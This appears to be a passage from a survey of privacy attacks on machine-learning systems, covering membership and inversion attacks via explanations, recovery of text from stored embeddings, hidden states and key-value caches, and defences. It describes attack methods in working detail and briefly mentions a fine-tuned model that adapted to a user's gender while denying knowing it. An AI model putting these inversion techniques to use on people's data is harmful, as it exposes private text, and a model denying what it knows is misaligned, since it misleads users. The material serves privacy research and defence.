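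Unusual records often appeared more frequently. In the photographs, the rate was 84% for images containing birds. Among the diabetic patients, it was 100% for children under ten, who made up only 0.2% of the data, or about four children in a training set of 2,000. Black people in the census data were an exception, appearing in 16% of cases compared with 21% overall. Shokri and colleagues suggest that their incomes were easier for the model to predict, so it relied less on individual records.

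These tests used simple models and small training sets, partly because calculating influence exactly requires retraining the model once for each record. With larger training sets, the share of records that revealed themselves fell slowly, but the number of such records rose.

Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, compared seven explanation methods on heart-disease and census tables. Nearest-neighbour explanations, which show the training records most similar to the user's input, were the worst at revealing whether a record was in the training data. A training record's most similar record is itself, so the attack was 100% accurate in every test. Attacks on counterfactuals were more than 60% accurate when the tool chose them from the training data. According to Müssener and colleagues, developers usually choose this option to make counterfactuals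 realistic. Synthetic counterfactuals would avoid disclosing anyone's record, though an attacker could still use them to copy the model.

Plots that summarise a whole model varied more in how much they revealed. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Attacks on it often performed close to chance, particularly when the features were categories that many people shared. An individual conditional expectation plot instead draws a separate line for every training record. Müssener and colleagues could use these lines to reconstruct a large share of the complete training records when the model was a neural network, but none when it was a decision tree. A decision tree gives many people the same score, so an attacker can't tell which point on a line matches the real record.

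SHAP was vulnerable in every test, but only because the attacker also had a plot of the SHAP values of all training records. Someone who receives a single SHAP explanation wouldn't have that plot. An operator that publishes such a plot to demonstrate openness may reveal more than it does through thousands of individual explanations.

### Recovering the details of the person explained

Unlike membership attacks, inversion attacks can affect someone whose record was never in the training data, because an explanation depends on the input it explains.

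In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues studied a service that predicts emotions from photographs of faces. Their attacker obtains the predicted emotions and a heat map, perhaps through a data breach, and uses a neural network to reconstruct the face. Reconstructions from predictions alone were poor and looked much the same for different people. When the attacker also had one heat map, a face-recognition model identified the person up to 33 times as often. When the service's task was to recognise celebrities, the increase was only 2.4-fold, probably because the predictions already revealed a lot about identity.

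Both figures need some caution. The emotion dataset contained 115 people, so random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, and a 33-fold improvement could still leave most faces unrecognised. The researchers also split the photographs between the service and the attacker, apparently without putting different people in each set. The attacker's network had therefore probably been trained on other pictures of the same faces, which would make them easier to identify than strangers' faces.

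Heat maps of plain gradients leaked less than Grad-CAM maps, which highlight broad regions that the network responded to. Maps that multiplied each gradient by the pixel's value leaked more than either, because they contain a distorted copy of the image. In a membership attack, these maps pose no more risk than plain gradients, because the attacker already has the record and can do the multiplication. This is a good reason to assess the risk of leaking the image separately from the risk of a membership attack.

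Supplying more maps also increased the risk. Supplying a map for each possible emotion raised the improvement in recognition from 33 to 39 times, and supplying the many partial maps that Grad-CAM combines into one raised it to 42 times. Zhao and colleagues note that the partial maps are useful for debugging but would overwhelm ordinary users, so an operator could keep them internal with little loss to those users. Withholding all maps didn't remove the risk, since substitute heat maps that the attacker derived from predictions still improved recognition by up to 2.15 times.

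For tables of personal data, inversion can be exact. In a linear model that treats features as independent, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose that a lender's model gives age a weight of 0.5, that the average age is 40, and that a customer's report lists a contribution of 6 from age. The customer's age is then

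40 + 6 / 0.5 = 52.

Oksuz and colleagues credit Toma and Kikuchi with showing that an attacker can recover a person's inputs without error from exact Shapley values if the model is linear. That person need not be in the training data, so methods that stop a model memorising its training records, including differentially private training, don't address this leak.

Commercial services usually return approximate values and often explain nonlinear models. Luo and colleagues showed that reports from Google, Microsoft and IBM explanation services can still reveal private details. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable models, and the attack was more reliable for features that had more influence on the prediction. The linear model suggests why. If the lender rounded contributions to whole numbers, a report of 6 would still place the customer's age between 51 and 53. If the weight were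 0.05, the same rounding would leave a range of 20 years. Rounding therefore protects unimportant features well, but customers most need to understand the features that matter most to the decision.

Explanations can reveal a sensitive attribute even when the model never received it. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Duddu and Boutet, who inferred race or sex from the explanations of such models because other features correlated with the missing attribute. The explanations allowed better guesses than the predictions did, across four datasets and four types of model.

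### The right to explanation and the right to privacy

In *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (2024), Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues argue that these attacks threaten both the right to explanation and the right to privacy. Operators have a reason to withhold unsafe explanations, which would deprive people of a means of challenging decisions. The conflict is narrower for some attacks than for others. The 52-year-old who is told how age affected a loan decision already knows their own age. Their privacy suffers only if someone else obtains the report, so the lender can reduce the risk by restricting access to its copies and deleting them when no longer needed. The customer may also need a warning not to post the report online.

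Explanations that show training records conflict more directly with privacy, because one person's explanation can reveal another person's data. Shokri and colleagues worry that minorities could be harmed whether or not their records are shown. Minorities are often more likely to have their records revealed when an operator shows influential ones, but if the operator leaves out unusual records to protect them, they may get worse explanations of the decisions made about them.

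Some explanations may protect privacy only because they are inaccurate. Shokri and colleagues suspect that LIME and SmoothGrad resist membership attacks because they probe the model with unrealistic inputs, for which training never determined its behaviour. If a model has memorised someone's record, an accurate explanation of its prediction for that person should reflect this. The suspicion is untested, and DeepLeak's results suggest that operators can remove much of the leakage with a modest loss of usefulness. However, Milli and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers had no agreed measure of explanation quality, so a 3.3% loss on one measure could be much larger for a customer who needs to know why a bank refused them.

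A company's interest in keeping its model secret is of a different kind. Milli and colleagues list commercial value and the risk that people will game the system among the reasons for secrecy, as well as the protection of training data. An operator can often serve the customer without releasing the most revealing output. Someone contesting a refusal needs to know the main reasons and perhaps one realistic way to change the result. They have little use for an exact gradient, a plot with a line for every past applicant, or dozens of counterfactuals.

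Nguyen and colleagues point out that membership inference could also help people detect that a model was trained on their data without permission. An operator that removes every trace of membership from its explanations would make such use harder to discover.

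## Stored text embeddings

A company that shows users no explanations may still store embeddings of everything they write, believing that embeddings keep a text's meaning but not its words. This belief has some basis, because developers train embedding models to give similar vectors to the lithium question and a paraphrase of it, and nobody can read a sentence by looking at a list of 1,536 numbers.

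The belief also made it easier to pay another firm to run the database. The customer sends the host only embeddings, the host returns the positions of the closest matches, and the customer looks up the texts on its own machines. Willison (2025) describes a related arrangement at Cursor, a coding assistant. In privacy mode, which the company says half its users turn on, Cursor stores embeddings and disguised file paths but not the code. In security notes that Willison quotes, Cursor acknowledges that researchers have reversed embeddings. It expects an attack on its database to be somewhat difficult, because known methods need access to the embedding model and work on short strings, but it accepts that an intruder could learn things about customers' code.

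An embedding is large enough to store the exact words of a short text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, recording one token takes about 15 bits, so a 32-token text takes fewer than 500 bits. A vector of 768 numbers, at the usual 32 bits each, has room for more than 24,000 bits. Only experiments can show whether an embedding preserves the wording and whether an attacker can recover it.

### Guessing and correcting

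In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues treated inversion as a search for the text whose embedding lies closest to a stolen vector e:

x̂ = arg max cos(Φ(x), e), over all texts x.

Here Φ is the embedding model, and cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. An attacker can't try every text, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ texts of 32 tokens. The researchers' method, vec2text, uses one language model to guess a text from the vector and another to correct the guess. The attacker embeds each guess with Φ and compares the result with the stolen vector. The correcting model uses the difference to rewrite the text, and the cycle repeats.

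One test sentence was about the glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen, Germany. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birthday, year and town, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right year and profession, but even at a similarity of 0.99 the day and town were still wrong. The third differed from the original by one comma, and the fourth matched it exactly.

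In its strongest setting, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from embeddings made by GTR-base, an open model. In the same test, an earlier method that made a single guess got about half the words right and recovered no passage exactly. Vec2text's repeated corrections to its guesses depended on access to the embedding model. In a separate comparison, the correcting model recovered 52% of texts after 50 rounds when it was given the embeddings of its guesses, and 4% when it was not. A company can't rely on denying attackers that access if it uses a model that anyone can download or pay to query.

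Shorter texts were much easier to recover exactly. With an OpenAI model of the time, exact recovery fell from 61% at 32 tokens to 8% at about 81, although the longer reconstructions still had a token F1 of 84 out of 100. On collections of documents averaging about 128 tokens, F1 was between 52 and 65. Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens, about the length of the lithium question, were the easiest, with 66% recovered exactly.

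Morris and colleagues also found that, in clinical notes, vec2text was best at recovering generic words such as "arrived" and worst at recovering specialised ones such as "hypoxic". It reconstructed one fake surname, Arntson, as Arpson. This counts as a failure under exact matching, but it might be enough to identify a patient.

The same kind of decoding is useful for research. *ctELM* (2026) presents language models that decode and manipulate embeddings of clinical trials, and it cites attacks such as vec2text as background.

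### Repeating the test

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the experiments of Morris and colleagues and recovered 94% of the 32-token passages, slightly more than the original 92%. They used the inversion models that Morris and colleagues had released, so they confirmed the measurement but did not test whether a newly trained model would do as well.

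The replication researchers could not reproduce the 61% result for OpenAI's embeddings. The original researchers had not released the inversion model trained on 32-token texts, and the version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token texts. At 81 tokens, where the replication used the right model, its results almost exactly matched the original ones. An attacker may therefore need an inversion model suited to the length of the stolen texts, and withholding a trained model can stop someone who depends on released tools.

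Seputis and colleagues also embedded passwords from a 2015 leak. The inversion model for OpenAI's embeddings, which was not trained on passwords, recovered 36% of those rated easy, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The model for GTR-base recovered none. Passwords such as "tribon1399" have little meaning to preserve, so recovering even some of them exactly is strong evidence that embeddings can record the characters themselves.

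### Commercial embeddings in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes trained new vec2text models for two commercial services and for GTR-base. They tested each on 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long, with up to five rounds of correction. This table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly:

| Category | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base (open) |
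|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These rates are far too high for a company to assume that embeddings hide the text, but they don't show which service is safest. Each result comes from a single training run, and the first-guess model for OpenAI's embeddings was trained for about four times as many steps as the one for GTR-base. Part of OpenAI's higher rate may therefore reflect a better-trained attack.

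The rates are also not an upper limit, because an attacker who puts in more effort than Elaasar and Lopes did could probably recover more. The original study recovered 92% of passages from GTR-base embeddings, but it trained and tested on Wikipedia text and allowed up to 50 rounds of correction with a wider search. Without the wider search, its exact-match rate was only 41%, even on 32-token texts.

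The 47.4% figure is based on 800 texts, so sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points either way. The health-related texts were prompts containing words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not patient records. Many may have followed stock patterns like "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete easily. The lithium question contains none of the selection keywords and, at 42 characters, is shorter than any text in the test.

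Code was the hardest to recover, which somewhat supports Cursor's view that its database would be hard to reverse. But the snippets were only one or two lines long, and a 9.8% chance of exact recovery is still serious if a line contains a password.

Elaasar and Lopes did not count recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details. Their closest substitute is BERTScore, which was above 87 out of 100 for every prose category. They did not run the attack on shuffled embeddings to see how well unrelated sentences would score, so it is hard to tell how much of the reported score came from the embeddings. The missing baseline matters less for exact matches, since a language model could rarely guess 60 characters correctly without the embedding.

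Training the attack on OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. Elaasar and Lopes did not release their trained inversion models, but they did release their code, so anyone with similar equipment could train their own in under three days.

### Attacks that need less preparation

ZSInvert, a method from 2025, does not train a separate inversion model for each embedding model. It uses a general language model to propose wording and searches for text whose embedding matches the target. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared ZSInvert with the paper's own attack on embeddings with added noise. For one embedding model, ZSInvert's texts had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals but a token F1 of only 12, while the paper's attack reached an F1 of 63 with a lower similarity of 0.86. As in Mahendran and Vedaldi's work on images, matching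 the vector was easier than recovering the input.

Other methods also need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which needs a few leaked vectors and query access to the embedding model, and Zero2Text, which needs only query access. According to the paper's overview, every reconstruction attack requires either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

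In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted information from text embeddings without knowing which model produced them. Their attacker has a large collection of these vectors and knows only that the texts are in English. Different embedding models arrange meanings in similar patterns, so the attacker can train a translator that converts the stolen vectors into those of a familiar model, then apply existing tools to them.

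With this approach and a zero-shot inverter, the attacker learned something about up to 80% of a sample of 50 emails from the energy company Enron, depending on the pair of embedding models. A language model judged whether each reconstruction revealed any information, which is a low bar. One successful example conveyed little more than that the email concerned an expense report, while others revealed names, companies and financial information.

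Jha and colleagues also tried to infer diseases from the embeddings of patient records. The attacker chose ten of 2,673 disease descriptions for each record and succeeded if at least one applied. For embedding models of different families, the best success rate was 36%, compared with 13% without translation. The method needs many embeddings. In one test, a translator trained on 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model found the right match among 8,192 candidates 81% of the time, while one trained on 10,000 did so 1% of the time. Keeping the embedding model's name secret is therefore weak protection for a large database, though a thief with a small one would have to identify the model some other way.

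### Defences and their effect on search

An operator could make text harder to recover from embeddings by altering them before storing them. *TextCrafter* (2025) sets out two conflicting goals for this defence: an attacker should recover much less of the text, while search and other uses should work as well as before.

The simplest alteration is to add random noise. Morris and colleagues measured search quality with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each number in the vector reduced this score only from 0.302 to 0.296, while the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell from 80 to 10. Ten times as much noise made the search useless, with a score of 0.002, because noise adds up over the vector's 768 numbers. The lower level moves a vector by about 0.28 in total, and the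 higher level moves it by 2.8, nearly three times the length of a typical embedding scaled to length 1.

The lower noise level seemed to protect the text with little downside, but the attacker in that test had not prepared for noise. Wang and colleagues tested a prepared attacker at the same noise level and on the same embedding model. Noise cut the ordinary attack's BLEU score from 63 to 13, but the prepared attack scored 49. The ordinary attack's token F1 fell from 87 to 50, while the prepared attack scored 77. The unprepared attacker therefore still recovered about half the words, which BLEU doesn't reflect because it counts matching sequences. With twice the noise, the prepared attacker still had an F1 of 72.

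Rounding may have the same weakness. When Seputis and colleagues rounded each number to 8 bits, the average search score over five collections barely changed (from 0.368 to 0.366), but the average BLEU score fell from 51 to 21. For short Quora questions, BLEU fell only from 36 to 27. They warn that an attacker could train an inversion model on rounded vectors. A rounded vector of 768 numbers can still hold over 6,000 bits, many times what a short text needs, so BLEU may have fallen mostly because the inversion model wasn't trained on such vectors.

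Another proposal was to multiply every embedding by a secret number. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that an attacker can undo this by rescaling the vectors to a standard length, and they consider it no defence at all.

Feng and colleagues' own defence, SHAQ, keeps the document's embedding out of the database. A language model writes ten queries that someone might use to find the document, and the operator stores the embeddings of those queries instead. The researchers measured how much text an attacker could recover with ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in single words. On ten collections of texts cut to 32 tokens, the average score was 91 out of 100 without a defence, 40 with noise and 27 with SHAQ. An attacker who knew how SHAQ worked reached 34. SHAQ lowered the search score from 0.43 to 0.42 on average, but from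 0.41 to 0.34 in a collection of arguments. It also requires the database to hold ten vectors for every document.

SHAQ protects documents better than noise does against an informed attacker, but the information that still leaks could be the sensitive part. For example, a query written for a patient's note about lithium would probably mention lithium. The queries overlap with the documents by about 28 on the same measure, so the ordinary attack was probably recovering the queries quite well. Together, a document's ten queries contained between 48% and 80% of its tokens, depending on the collection.

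### Protecting embeddings as if they were text

Morris and colleagues recommend giving embeddings the same technical, and perhaps legal, protection as the text they came from. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention policies appropriate to the source text. The evidence supports these recommendations well for short prose, because attackers have recovered a substantial share of such texts word for word, and the low-overhead defences have either failed against a prepared attacker or not been tested against one.

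The rule has not been measured as directly for long documents. The main vec2text experiments used texts of at most 128 tokens, whereas many embedding models accept thousands, and a single vector gives an attacker less information than a hidden state for every token. A company with long documents or source code could reasonably argue that a thief would recover only fragments.

There are two reasons to apply the rule anyway. First, companies often split long documents into short passages before embedding them, and an attacker may be able to combine what the separate embeddings reveal. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that exploits links between related search results instead of treating each vector in isolation. Second, attacks improve after a theft. A company that assessed its database in early 2023 with the best single-guess method would have found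 that almost no text could be recovered exactly. Vec2text appeared that October, and anyone who had copied the vectors in the meantime could have used it on them.

The rule changes little for a company that already gives its texts and embeddings the same protection. A company that sent embeddings to a contractor because it was unwilling to send the text could still use the contractor, but it would need the same contracts, access limits and deletion dates as for the text itself. Some companies that handle confidential documents have begun to plan for the risk. *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale* (Hussain, 2026) calls embedding reversal an emerging security threat and describes how Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, designs its systems with that threat in mind.

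Embeddings are harder to redact than text. An operator can search a document for a patient's name and black it out, but no single number in the embedding holds the name, so the operator has to remove such details before computing it. If a user deletes the lithium question, the operator also has to delete its embedding, or a recoverable copy may remain.

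## Hidden states inside a language model

An attacker can often recover a short text from a single embedding. Hidden states provide much more data, because the model computes a separate vector for every token at every layer. The lithium question is about a dozen tokens long and Llama 3.3 70B uses 8,192 numbers per token, so one layer's hidden states for that question contain nearly 100,000 numbers.

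Ordinary users never receive a model's hidden states, but others may. An operator might run the first layers of a model on its own machines and rent a contractor's server for the rest. It might let an outside auditor monitor the hidden states for signs of unsafe behaviour, or store part of the computation to speed up a long conversation. Anyone who obtains the hidden states can try to recover the exact prompt, or use an activation decoder to describe the states in words.

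### Why different prompts give different states

Many operations inside a language model individually discard information. Normalisation, for example, rescales a vector, so two vectors of different lengths can come out the same. Researchers therefore often assumed that different prompts could produce the same hidden state, which would make it impossible to recover the exact prompt from that state.

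Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens in the type of model that most chatbots use. In symbols,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ), with probability 1.

Here s and s′ are two prompts, θ is the set of trained weights, and r is the final layer's hidden state at the prompt's last token. A function with this property is called injective.

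The proof takes two prompts and asks which weights would make them collide. Let

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between their final states. The components of these models are smooth enough that D is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different states. Collisions can then happen only on the "line", and weights chosen at random have zero probability of landing there.

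The result still holds after any finite number of training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume, such as the line. The result also covers all prompts at once, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many pairs of prompts.

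The theorem assumes smooth components, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and training steps of a limited size. Someone could build an exception by hand, for example by giving two words identical entries in the model's vocabulary table. The proof also doesn't cover quantization, which rounds numbers to save memory, because rounding isn't smooth.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between two states, so a tiny difference could disappear in rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in six language models. They used 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code, and found no collisions among about five billion pairs of last-token states. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair in the final layer was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. They then took the ten prompts with the most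 similar states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This produced about 343 billion pairs for one small Gemma model, again without a collision.

Three models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits also had no collisions, and their closest final states were further apart than in the unrounded versions. Two larger models, with 14 billion and 70 billion parameters, had no collisions either.

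These tests can cover only a tiny share of possible prompts, and on a real computer some collisions must exist. A final state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so specifying a 4,000-token prompt takes about 68,000 bits, and there are more such prompts than possible final states. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and their number is no reason to expect a collision for a prompt as short as the lithium question.

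### Working back one token at a time

Even if every prompt has its own hidden state, recovering the prompt from that state could be infeasible. A cryptographic hash, for example, gives practically every document a different code, but there is no efficient way to recover an arbitrary document from its code. Hidden states are easier to reverse because a language model reads from left to right, so the state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it.

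Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three letters, a, b and c, and the secret prompt "ab". The attacker has the model and the stolen hidden states at both positions. The attacker runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and compares the results with the first stolen state. Only "a" matches, so the attacker next tries "aa", "ab" and "ac", and only "ab" matches the second state.

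This takes at most six trials, compared with up to nine for guessing whole two-letter prompts. The gap grows rapidly with prompt length. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, the attacker needs at most T × V trials instead of up to Vᵀ. With 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, that is at most about a million trials instead of up to about 10⁹⁴.

Nikolaou and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, SipIt, and proved that it recovers the exact prompt under the theorem's assumptions. SipIt needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. An attacker with only the last state can't confirm the first token before moving on to the second. The theorem implies that the last state still identifies the whole prompt in principle, but the researchers left recovering it efficiently to future work.

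SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 100 million parameters. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and some were random strings, so the algorithm wasn't relying on predictable English. It also recovered all the 10-token prompts in a test on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. The Llama prompts took about nine minutes each on one graphics processor, which is slow for mass surveillance but fast enough for someone interested in a particular patient.

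The 4-bit test is weaker evidence about noise than it may seem. Nikolaou and colleagues describe the states as corrupted by rounding, but the attacker probably ran the same rounded model. If so, the trial states would contain the same errors as the stolen ones. A separate theorem addresses noise more directly, showing that recovery remains exact as long as the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

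*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studied when recovery fails, using a different algorithm on the last layer of GPT-2 small with 10-token prompts from web pages. The algorithm recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly in the standard setting and 97.5% when it checked more candidate tokens. On 100 prompts given to both algorithms, SipIt recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster, so the new algorithm is more useful for studying errors than as an attack.

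Most errors involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and commas, whose entries in the vocabulary table lie close to many others. Content words, including names and technical terms, were much easier to recover. The raw error counts exaggerate the contrast, since "the" is so common in English that it would appear often in any list of errors. But if the pattern holds, a partial recovery of the lithium question would be more likely to miss "on" than "lithium", and an exact-match rate would understate the harm.

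An attacker can also check the recovered text without seeing the original prompt, by running that text through the model and comparing the resulting hidden states with the original ones. Słowikowski and Majewski found that the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct recoveries than for failed ones.

### Long prompts and deeper layers

Most of these tests used prompts of 10 or 20 tokens. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested longer prompts and considered two realistic attackers. One is a company that runs some of a model's layers and receives hidden states from another machine. The other is a safety auditor who receives hidden states to check for falsehoods or attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and secretly keeps the states.

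For an attacker with the weights, Dong and colleagues adjusted all the tokens of a candidate prompt together until its hidden states resembled the stolen ones. They tested this on 479 instructions of up to 63 tokens, using a 32-layer Llama-2 model, and compared it with attacks that use only the model's output:

| What the attacker had | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
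| Hidden states, layer 2 | 53% | 88 |
| Hidden states, layer 8 | 48% | 83 |
| Hidden states, layer 16 | 32% | 69 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 27% | 75 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 (last) | 4% | 56 |
| Output probabilities | 25% | 75 |
| Output text | 16% | 76 |

The low score in this table at layer 32, the last layer, does not make that layer safe for an operator to share. The attack did worse there than one that used the chatbot's replies, but SipIt recovered prompts from GPT-2 in about the same time at every depth, so the low score probably reflects a weakness of the attack rather than a loss of information.

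The attack worked surprisingly well on long prompts. Dong and colleagues took the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections and attacked the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. With the best settings, the average token F1 was about 98 for mental-health questions and 97 for medical ones, though the attack reconstructed none of the long prompts perfectly. In one example, a pregnant woman described an argument with her ex-boyfriend over drop-off arrangements for her stepdaughter. The reconstruction turned "ex-boyfriend" into "ex-boy boy friend" but preserved almost the whole story. A medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, several pages of text, was reconstructed with an F1 of 87. The attack also worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, where it scored higher than on the smaller model.

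In Dong and colleagues' second scenario, the auditor has no access to the weights but can obtain hidden states for texts of their own. The researchers used such pairs of texts and hidden states to train a model that translates hidden states back into text, and it reached an F1 of 82 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore doesn't stop an auditor with this access from recovering prompts. The attack depends on training texts similar to the ones the auditor wants to recover, so unusual prompts should be safer.

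### Stored caches and shared servers

Most chatbots already store something close to their hidden states. Each new token in a reply depends on all the earlier ones, and recomputing everything each time would be slow, so the operator keeps a *key-value cache*. This cache holds two vectors per token at each layer, both computed from the hidden states. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025), operators usually encrypt the connection to the user but store the cache and move it between machines unencrypted, because encrypting many gigabytes would slow the service down.

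Luo and colleagues assume the attacker has the cache and the model's weights. The attacker tries possible next tokens, as in the three-letter example, and compares the resulting cache entries with the stolen ones. The researchers tested this on real chatbot conversations and five models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. When the attacker could first observe caches for known inputs, the reconstructions had ROUGE-L scores between 98 and 100 out of 100. One layer's cache was enough, and the last layer revealed about as much as the first, which supports the view that depth offers little protection. When the attacker could not first observe caches for known inputs, scores ranged from 36 to 84.

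The attack depends heavily on having the right weights. When Luo and colleagues used the public Llama-3.1-8B to attack a fine-tuned version of it, the prepared attack scored 87 at the first layer, 12 in the middle and 48 at the last. They call this attack highly effective, but that is fair only for the first layer. Using LLaMA-7B to attack LLaMA-2-7B, a separately trained model of the same size, failed completely. Someone who steals only the cache of a closed model would therefore struggle to read it with this method, but the cloud company that hosts the model may have both the cache and the weights.

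An attacker can also load a stolen cache into the model and ask the model to repeat the conversation. This attack produced less exact copies, with an average ROUGE-L of 42, and required the cache from every layer.

Some attacks work without access to the cache. To save work, a service may reuse one customer's cache when another customer's prompt starts the same way, which makes the second reply arrive sooner. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how an attacker posing as an ordinary customer can submit guesses and use such signs of reuse to reconstruct someone else's prompt piece by piece. The PromptPeek attack, summarised in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), detects reuse from a change in the order in which the service handles requests.

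Luo and colleagues consider these guessing attacks impractical on modern systems that reuse caches in blocks of 16 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁸⁰ possible blocks, but they are not all equally likely. If a clinic's patients all fill in the same form, most of a block may be public, and the attacker has to guess only the part that differs. Operators can stop the leak by never sharing caches between customers, but this slows replies and uses more memory.

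### Protecting hidden states

Distorting hidden states to protect them is difficult because the next layer has to use them. Dong and colleagues tried rounding the states, randomly dropping some of the numbers, adding noise to the model's input, and adding noise designed to provide differential privacy. None of these stopped the auditor's attack without greatly reducing the quality of the model's answers. Stored embeddings have the same tradeoff, since too much noise ruins the search.

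Stored caches are easier to protect because nobody has to compute with them while they're in storage. Luo and colleagues propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret transformations that the operator can reverse. In their tests, it reduced the output of all three of their attacks to random noise, left the model's accuracy almost unchanged and usually added less than 1% to response times. The results are impressive, but the same team designed both the attacks and the defence. KV-Cloak also can't protect against a contractor who needs the usable numbers to run the next layer.

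Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that hidden states need the same legal protection as the prompts they came from. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued that a language model's weights are not personal data because training turns records into abstract numbers. Even if that argument holds for weights, it doesn't apply to hidden states, because an attacker with the right access can turn them back into the user's exact words.

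### Decoders that answer questions

Exact recovery gives an attacker the text the user typed. An activation decoder might also reveal what the model inferred from that text, such as bipolar disorder from a question about lithium that doesn't name the condition.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their decoders, which they call activation oracles, on about a million examples whose answers they knew from the original text. Some examples were questions about a chatbot's instructions, such as what tone it was supposed to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the decoders had to supply nearby words. The researchers then tested whether the decoders could recover information that wasn't in the text.

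In one test, the target model had learned its user's gender during fine-tuning. It adapted its answers to that gender but denied knowing it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that the decoder is almost always right on this task. A model's refusal to discuss a user's traits therefore doesn't hide them from someone with access to its hidden states. But every training example had pointed to the same gender, so the test doesn't show how well a decoder would profile a stranger from one ordinary question.

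In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the decoder about details such as the person's favourite food. The decoder was right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Yet the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly. An attacker who can question such a model has little reason to use a decoder, unless the model has learned to withhold the information.

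### Decoders that describe a state

Natural language autoencoders don't need a question, so they can reveal things an investigator wouldn't have thought to ask about. If V is the copy of the model that describes a hidden state h, and R is the copy that rebuilds it from the description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the average rebuilding error

L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖².

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained,

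1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect rebuild would score 1. Before the main training, both copies practise on written summaries of text, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if R always guessed the average. It doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true. Suppose V described the lithium question as "a thyroid patient asks about painkillers", and R had learned to turn that phrase into the right hidden state. The score would be excellent even though the description was wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general objection that a description can contain enough information to identify a hidden state while being false about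 what the state represents.

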